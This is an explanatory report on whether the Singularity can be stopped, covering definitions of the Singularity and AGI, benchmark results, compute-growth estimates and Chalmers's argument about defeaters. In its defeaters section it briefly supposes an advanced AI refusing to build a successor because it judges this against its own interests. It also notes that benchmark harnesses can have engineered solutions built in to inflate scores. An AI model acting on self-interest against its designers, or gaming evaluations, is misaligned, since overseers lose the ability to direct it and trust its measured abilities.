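# Can the Singularity be stopped, and is business as usual still plausible?

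## What the question asks

The Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which artificial intelligence (AI) far surpasses human ability, largely because AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. Some forecasters expect it within years, while others expect AI to matter about as much as the internet did and to spread slowly enough for schools, firms and governments to adjust. The two questions here are whether anyone could stop the transition and whether the coming decades might still look much like recent ones. Both answers depend on terms that writers define differently, including "Singularity."

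### Three senses of "Singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it grows towards infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, traces the word's use in discussions of technology to an obituary for the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In it, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

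The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion is a loop strong enough to make progress accelerate sharply. Good would not predict what would follow, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", he wrote.

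Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, put that ignorance at the centre of the concept. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared this with evolution. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations faster still would outpace humans in the same way. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

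In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued from a trend in which each generation of technology helps to build the next, so that progress compounds. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about as much progress as 20,000 years at the pace of the early 2000s. He defined the Singularity as the period when change becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. Vinge thought we could not see past the Singularity, but Kurzweil described life after it in some detail, including people who merge with their machines and live as long as they like.

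Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2007, sorted these ideas into three schools: intelligence explosion, event horizon (Vinge's failure of prediction) and accelerating change. The schools support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, anyone who extends a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that a world full of superhuman minds is predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. They also assume that those minds would not make computing power grow faster than the curve, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

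Whether anyone could stop the Singularity depends partly on which sense of the word we mean. An intelligence explosion is a process that needs inputs such as chips, researchers and money, which people can measure and perhaps withhold. A prediction horizon is a limit on what forecasters can know once superhuman AI exists, however it came about. Accelerating change is a pattern across the whole history of technology, and AI is one instance of it. This report's question is mainly about a transition close to the intelligence explosion Good described, and a prediction horizon is a likely consequence of that transition.

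None of this requires infinite growth. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, though steep enough to look vertical. Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that a mathematical singularity, meaning growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, arises only under hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises along with the thing that grows. In any real system, friction slows growth well before that date and the curve flattens into an S. The common objection that nothing grows forever is correct and rules out the mathematical singularity, but it doesn't rule out the Singularity, because an S-curve can flatten far above human ability.

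### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers now rarely use it. They prefer other terms, which describe different things.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The definition concerns effects and leaves aside how closely a machine resembles a human mind. A system that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might qualify if it sped up technology enough. Because "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any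 of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about such a transition.
- It could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human labour.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

To count as transformative, AI would have to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which is a higher bar than most readers suppose. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example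 of AI surveillance, which might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent but would still fall far short of an industrial revolution.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the ability of a typical human at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ over which human and which tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median person. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult and divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities taken from intelligence testing, such as reading, reasoning and long-term memory. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, ask whether a system can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A model that drafted excellent contracts but remembered nothing from one day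 to the next might do well on RAND's definition but would fail the ten-ability one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes AI that can already do a task from AI that can learn to do it, and notes that confusion over the term has allowed some writers to declare that AGI is already here.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms even large organisations of people across most cognitive work. Older definitions, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, require AI to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues give a more concrete comparison, in which a superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They specify 2010 because experts with newer tools might win by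 building a superintelligence first. Company leaders have recently shifted from talking about AGI to talking about superintelligence, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that such shifts change what people will count as progress.

Effective compute, an input to all of this, is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of each unit of computing. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. This growth might yield steady gains in ability, exponential ones or something in between, so ten times the effective compute does not necessarily mean ten times the ability.

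### Two meanings of "business as usual"

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky defines business as usual as a world where the economy grows by a few percent a year and people notice change but can keep up with it, even if they take some extra years to adapt. He doubts that such a world can last. At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be some 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. The arithmetic is sound, but it is compatible with ordinary growth for the whole of this century and many after it, so the case against business as usual in the near future has to come from AI itself.

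In the AI industry, however, the phrase can mean the continued scaling of models, data and computing power. Genewein and colleagues call this "business-as-usual" and list it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. If the industry goes on as it has for a decade, it may therefore end ordinary work and ordinary growth for everybody else. The phrase has been similarly ambiguous in environmental forecasting. The 1972 book *Limits to Growth* presented twelve computer-simulated futures for the world. In the one labelled "business as usual", nobody changed course and civilisation collapsed by 2050, according to Physics World's *The climate is doomed if we continue to be fixated by economic growth*.

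"The current course" means AI companies and governments continuing to act as they do now. "Business as usual" means a future in which growth, work and institutions change at roughly the pace of recent decades. Forecasters disagree about whether the current course leads to business as usual.

### Three hard cases

Suppose first that AI never improves beyond its December 2026 level, but everyone comes to use it. Those systems would still be very capable. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has already proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean; translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to be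 AGI.

Some of these feats are very expensive, but they would get cheaper. The same researchers estimate that better chips and algorithms alone cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a $1 billion job would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. They call the result Cognitive Industrialization, in which the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap, standard commodity. This world has no Singularity, because AI's abilities have stopped rising, but business as usual could still end. Whether the frozen AI would be transformative is harder to say. It depends on how many whole jobs 2026 systems can do, because a job with even one step that needs a person is limited by how fast that person can work.

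In another possible world, superhuman AI exists but governments keep it out of most uses. This AI is not transformative under Karnofsky's definition by effects, since society has hardly changed, but it may be under his detailed definition, which a system can meet through its capabilities even if nobody uses it. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. The definition by effects is the better guide to whether business as usual survives.

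AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between ability and use. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues review, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording probably explains part of the 69-year gap, because rephrasing a question about the same milestone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Much also depends on which uses governments allow. A ban with exemptions for weapons and surveillance would leave open one of the routes to transformation in Karnofsky's test.

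In the remaining case, science speeds up while the economy keeps growing by its usual few percent. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprints a review of Kurzweil's book from 2005 that describes a similar split. The book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship, while anyone with an internet connection could download many books in minutes. Computing had advanced rapidly, but change outside that narrow sector had "slowed to a crawl". AI-driven science could likewise produce discoveries faster than factories and hospitals can put them to use.

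Open Philanthropy's writers disagree on whether this would be transformative. Karnofsky gave a speed-up of science on the scale of the Scientific Revolution as one example of transformative AI. But on Muehlhauser's chart, the Scientific Revolution changed human welfare far less than the Industrial Revolution did, so a repeat of it would not qualify. The difference may be in how long they allow for effects to appear. The Industrial Revolution followed the Scientific Revolution by a century or more, and people living in between could not have known whether such a change was coming. A few years of ordinary growth statistics would therefore be weak evidence against a transformation.

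### Three questions in place of one

One section of Vinge's essay is titled "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", and his answer combines questions that need different evidence. He conceded that the Singularity might never happen, because brains might be far more powerful than most researchers thought and hardware progress might level off before matching them. He then argued that if it can happen it will, because the advantages of automation are so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Elsewhere he briefly mentioned a future without superhuman minds, in which people have a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorb.

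One question is whether AI progress would stop by itself. That would take a plateau, a long period in which the best AI systems barely improve. A slowdown would only lower the rate of progress. The relevant evidence concerns chips, energy, data and money, and whether new ideas are getting harder to find.

Whether society would absorb AI gradually is a question about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use after its invention. The evidence comes from firms, workers, regulators and the history of earlier technologies. Whether people could stop AI depends on politics and enforcement, and the answer may differ for a halt (an indefinite stop), a pause (a temporary one) and pacing (a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier AI development).

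People often take evidence about one of these for evidence about another. If a company buys AI tools and its output doesn't rise, that is evidence about diffusion, but commentators may cite it as a sign that the technology has stopped improving. A record score on a difficult test is evidence against a plateau, but it is little help in predicting how soon offices will change. Even careful lists mix the categories. Sarma and colleagues name five things that could bring on another "AI winter", a period of stalled research: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. The first three could happen without anyone wanting AI to stop, but backlash and regulation involve people who do.

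People could also prevent the Singularity and still lose business as usual. If the world stopped building more capable AI tomorrow, AI would stay at its 2026 level but keep getting cheaper for as long as chips and software improved. If AI spread slowly, the reverse could happen for a time, with daily life much as before while the systems inside the laboratories kept improving.

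## Whether AI matches the average person at most mental work

One premise in the case for an early Singularity is that AI already matches the average person at most mental work. As of December 2026, the best models are far better than most people at short, self-contained tasks in text, mathematics and code. It is less clear that they match the average person at mental work as a whole. Models still misread pictures that most adults find easy, sometimes fail questions they have just answered correctly, and have not yet shown that they can learn a job over months. Whether these exceptions make the premise false depends on how it is interpreted.

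### What the claim means

Many well-known AI tests demand more than the average person can do. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), for example, consists of academic questions at the frontier of human knowledge. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the AI company Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 74.2% of them correctly using tools. Most people could answer very few, so a model could get nearly all of them wrong and still beat the average person.

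On the other hand, the average person is an amateur at almost every kind of paid work. An AI could draft contracts and balance accounts better than the average person and still be worse than everyone who does those things for a living. In principle, the same could be true of every profession, which would leave the AI unemployable.

Saying that humans can do a task doesn't mean that the average person can. On *ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 puzzles about abstraction and analogy, people solved about 69% of the puzzles on average, but at least two participants solved 96% of them. One puzzle relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew. A model that solved 80% of the puzzles would beat the average participant, but a journalist could still truthfully report that it fell short of humans.

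"Most" depends on how we divide up mental work and how much weight we give each part. The scores and weights in this table are invented:

| Kind of work | AI's score (average person = 100) | Equal weights | Weights by hours in one office job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and summarising | 140 | 20% | 15% |
| Calculating and coding | 160 | 20% | 10% |
| Recalling facts | 120 | 20% | 10% |
| Interpreting images and scenes | 70 | 20% | 25% |
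| Learning a role over months | 30 | 20% | 40% |
| Share of work at 100 or above | | 60% | 35% |

This AI matches the average person at most mental work with equal weights, but not with weights that follow the hours in the office job. Its average score also falls, from 104 to about 79. Equal weights are suited to asking how broad AI's abilities are, while hours are better for asking how much of somebody's job it could do.

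"Matches" can refer to an AI's best attempt or to every attempt. If an AI gets each step of a task right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would measure whether AI makes more of them.

### The ten-domain score

The most systematic attempt to put one number on general ability is the ten-ability definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's test scores go together. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI. The researchers graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

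| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned more than half of the points but full marks in only two of the ten abilities. Neither model showed any appreciable ability in long-term memory storage, which means learning new things and keeping them. Sample tasks include recalling the main conflict in a film the user showed the model last weekend, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models could quickly retrieve what they had learned in training, but they made up facts so often that they got none of the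 four points for accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% describes somebody who has mastered every area they test, which is more than a college degree implies. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of an average person's ability. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride and a calculus problem with an unknown constant. Many adults would probably lose most of the points for mathematics, where GPT-5 lost none, but they would do well on memory storage, since nearly everybody can remember a film from last weekend.

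Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice and that the total score could mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also warn that AI developers can hide a weak ability by relying on a strong one. For example, a model with no long-term memory can hold a whole codebase in its working memory, but this takes a lot of computing power and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

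Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores at all, because a sum lets brilliance in one ability make up for helplessness in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores for the separate abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is –1. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between –1 and 1. In the scores he used, GPT-5's total is 58% and GPT-4's is 27%. His measure lowers these to 24% and 7%.

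These low figures depend heavily on the zero for memory storage. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and gets 16% for GPT-5. If the model had scored 30% on memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen by three points and its geometric mean to about 55%. Fourati tries the same change and also finds a large rise. His measure is therefore good for detecting a crippling gap, but it is a poor guide to how many tasks an AI can do, which is what "most" refers to.

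He also points out that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because puzzle scores can rise without any gain in generality. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in a contest that ended in December 2026 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with systems that run offline, but those scores do not mean the systems were 85% of the way to AGI.

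Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, and newer models perform far better than both. Tests from 2026 give a better idea of current models' reasoning, vision and reliability.

### Tests with ordinary people as the yardstick

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test made of small, original computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, not even the goal. Each move changes the picture, and the player has to work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols so that prior knowledge would help little.

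Ten members of the public tried each game in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve each one. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so matching it is somewhat harder than matching the average participant.

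An AI's score on a level is the human number of moves divided by the AI's number, with the result squared. An AI that used twice as many moves as people would score only 25%, even if it finished every level. The foundation cuts an attempt off at five times the human number of moves, so a finished level earns at least 4%. The best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, so they must have failed almost every level.

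Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a second setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and 100% in the second, according to Faisal.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. Under the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses the history when it gets long. OpenAI had already described how much this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

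Critics have questioned how much of the score is due to the model. The headline of Constantin (2026) is *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software around a model, and the worry is a serious one in general because engineers can build their own solutions into it. The ARC Prize Foundation found that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. But according to ARC Prize, Astra's second setup supplies memory and no strategy. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the higher score is the fairer one for comparing Astra with ordinary people.

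ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that AI can now match ordinary people at solving an unfamiliar problem in one sitting. It doesn't show much about vision, because the designers made the games easy to see.

The clearest remaining failures are in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, to test whether a model that answers one can also answer the others.

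The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models were far less consistent. The models had the abilities they needed but didn't always use them. Across twelve representative models, success on the question families was at least 98.5% when one good attempt out of four was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when every attempt had to succeed.

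These figures may overstate how unreliable AI is on easy questions in general. The researchers started from failures people had shared on social media, and they kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. People also miscount mugs occasionally, and a person who had to answer every variant several times probably wouldn't get a perfect score. The exam does show that a model's best performance doesn't reliably predict its worst.

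Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which divides sight into 21 abilities, has harder questions, so scores are lower. The best scores were 45.3% on recognising the content of text in images and 50.0% on visual reasoning. Every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model overall, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed a rival at perceiving colour.

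### Tests with experts as the yardstick

Other tests are closer to paid work and compare AI with professionals. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

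A success rate of 41.3% means that AI still loses to the professional on most projects. But the average person would also lose on most of them, and probably on more than Fable 5.2 does, because few people have the skills of more than one or two kinds of freelancer. This result can therefore support the claim that AI matches the average person while contradicting a stronger claim about workers. The gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models also matters, because claims about what "AI" can do usually refer to the best model.

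In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

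The models' failures in Epoch's research tasks were mostly failures of judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to fix the other faults by having AI check itself.

AI has done better at forecasting, which also takes judgement. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

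The humans in both contests were much better than average. People who enter a forecasting tournament have chosen to spend time on it, and the second team consisted of professionals. If AI ties with them, it is almost certainly ahead of the typical adult.

The difference between the two kinds of judgement may come from how clear the task is. A forecasting question is fully specified, and events eventually show who was right, so a developer can train a model on thousands of past examples. There is no settled answer to whether a research report opens with the right finding.

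### Whether human-level AI has already arrived

Several people took GPT-6 Astra's results as the arrival of AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester recounts the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and partly agrees with each of them. It considers Huang's post closer to marketing than to measurement, but accuses critics of shifting the standard from AGI towards superintelligence. Marcus co-wrote the ten-domain definition, and Forrester complains that he has since turned to a list of ten requirements in a bet, several of which look superhuman.

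Marcus's own assessment was more favourable than that exchange suggests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played. He denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, and he expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Epoch's results two months later fit that prediction fairly well.

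The complaint about moving goalposts is partly fair when applied to other sceptics. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gave several reasons for doubt, including that models couldn't finish a Pokémon game made for children and were weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Novel research and leading a company were never fair tests of average ability, since most people can't do novel research and hardly anyone leads a company.

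But some remaining objections can't be dismissed this way. Ordinary people can easily remember last week's conversation or count the people in a photograph, so critics who mention these tasks aren't asking for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues measure AGI only against the median person, yet they still treat it as a goal that may come within reach within a decade.

### How far the claim holds

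AI matches the average person at most tasks that have clear instructions, consist mainly of text or symbols and fit into one sitting, and it exceeds the average person at many of them. Even on expert-level tests, AI now either ties with experts or succeeds at a substantial rate, and matching experts means comfortably exceeding the average person. If mental tasks are listed by type and each type is counted once, it is reasonable to say that AI matches the average person at most of them.

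Visual perception is an exception, since the best models still fail at visual tasks that most people find trivial. Reliability is probably another, at least for tasks with many steps. That is harder to be sure of, because a model that gets 3% of easy questions wrong may make no more mistakes than a tired clerk. But the model's mistakes cause problems because they are hard to predict, whereas a person who can read one neon sign can usually read the next.

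Learning over months is the most important exception and has the least direct evidence. The zero for memory storage was GPT-5's score, and none of the newer tests follows a model through months in the same job. Better note-keeping has helped models a great deal within a single game, but new employees do much more than keep notes in their first year. They learn which colleague to ask, which rules people ignore and which of their own habits cause trouble. Until somebody tests AI over months of work, there will be little evidence that it matches ordinary people at this kind of learning.

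Epoch's employees have better judgement than current models about Epoch's research, but the average person couldn't do that research at all. The results therefore show that AI's judgement is worse than experts' in this work, but not whether it is worse than an ordinary person's.

Even if the claim were true without exceptions, it wouldn't settle whether AI can recursively improve itself or replace particular workers. Recursive self-improvement depends on how AI compares with the researchers who build AI systems, and an employer will compare AI with somebody who has done the job for years.

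## The argument that transformative AI is the default outcome

The case for a Singularity starts with AI matching the average person. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the other steps in 2010, and forecasters now make a similar case from trends in computing, investment and AI performance. Both conclude that advanced AI will come unless something prevents it. This is easier to defend than an unconditional prediction, but it leaves open how likely prevention is.

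### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine into a formal argument about three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

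1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

The timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

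One of his arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan should be able to produce it much faster. This premise was more controversial in 2010 than it is now, because he could still say then that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software has a similar limit, since a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning, the method behind today's models, is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

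For the third premise, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious potential flaw in the argument's structure. He still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences in ability between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design.

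Direct evidence about this feedback is scarce. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied it inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk complained, in a piece published by the think tank IEET, that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's article does define them, but each definition assumes that we can rank all minds on one scale of intelligence. He also gives a version without that assumption. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability, and it requires other abilities to rise along with that one. Chalmers calls the possibility that they won't a correlation obstacle. For example, AI might become extraordinarily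 good at programming without becoming much better at science or at making peace.

### What "absent defeaters" means

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, including disasters such as nuclear war and shortages of resources such as energy. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where nobody wants to take the next step, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. They can arise at any stage. For example, an AI+ might decline to build a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it judged that a successor would be against its interests.

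Not everything that could prevent a Singularity is a defeater. If it were, the argument would amount to the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, because they would make the third premise false by showing that the capacity to build much better systems never existed. Chalmers admits that the distinction is not sharp and that resource shortages could be classified either way.

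The conclusion is therefore conditional. A doctor can be right that an infection is fatal without treatment even if nearly everyone who has it is treated and recovers. Similarly, superintelligence could be the default outcome and still be unlikely, if defeaters are likely. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. On his account, then, people might stop the Singularity by choosing to, but the argument does not establish whether they will.

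### The present-day version

Most forecasters now argue from measured trends more than from the nature of intelligence. Their case has four premises:

1. The inputs to AI, mainly computing power, money and better algorithms, will keep growing fast.
2. AI's abilities will rise as the inputs grow.
3. Sufficiently able AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
4. No shock, limit or deliberate act will intervene.

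If all four premises are true, transformative AI will arrive. This conclusion is weaker than Chalmers's, because AI could transform society without being nearly as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice. The argument also doesn't require AI to improve itself, although self-improvement would make transformative AI arrive sooner. The fourth premise serves the same purpose as Chalmers's condition "absent defeaters". Without it, the first three support only the claim that transformative AI is the default outcome.

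The premises overlap a little. An electricity shortage could count against the first or the fourth, but a forecaster who counts it against both will end up too sceptical.

### How fast the inputs grow

The first premise rests on the growth in effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues estimate at roughly tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from hardware (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times). The hardware trend has lasted six decades, and the other two have lasted about one decade. The figure for algorithms comes from tracking how much computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of performance, such as that of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Newer estimates for current models put the algorithmic gain at about 6 times a year.

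If effective compute grew tenfold each year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of ten billion. For every copy of a model the world can run today, it could then in principle run ten billion, more than one for each living person. In practice, developers would use much of the new computing power for research and for larger models, which need more of it to run.

Small changes to the rates make an enormous difference over a decade:

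| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |
| The same, rounded down | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year instead of 3 | 22.5 times | 33 trillion times |
| Spending levels off after five years | 11.25 times, then 4.5 times | 330 million times |
| Spending levels off immediately | 4.5 times | 3.4 million times |
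| Spending levels off and algorithms stop improving | 1.5 times | 58 times |

The obvious objection is that spending cannot keep growing at its current rate. If it grows 2.5-fold each year, a company that spends $1 billion on hardware this year would spend about $9.5 trillion ten years from now. Shortages of power or data could also slow growth. Genewein and colleagues think the overall trend might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. They consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then.

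But even if spending levelled off immediately, effective compute would still grow by a factor of millions in a decade if the other two trends continued. This assumes that the trends are independent, which they may not be. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so progress on algorithms might slow if budgets stopped growing. The premise is therefore safe for the next few years, but not for growth by the full factor of ten billion.

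### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

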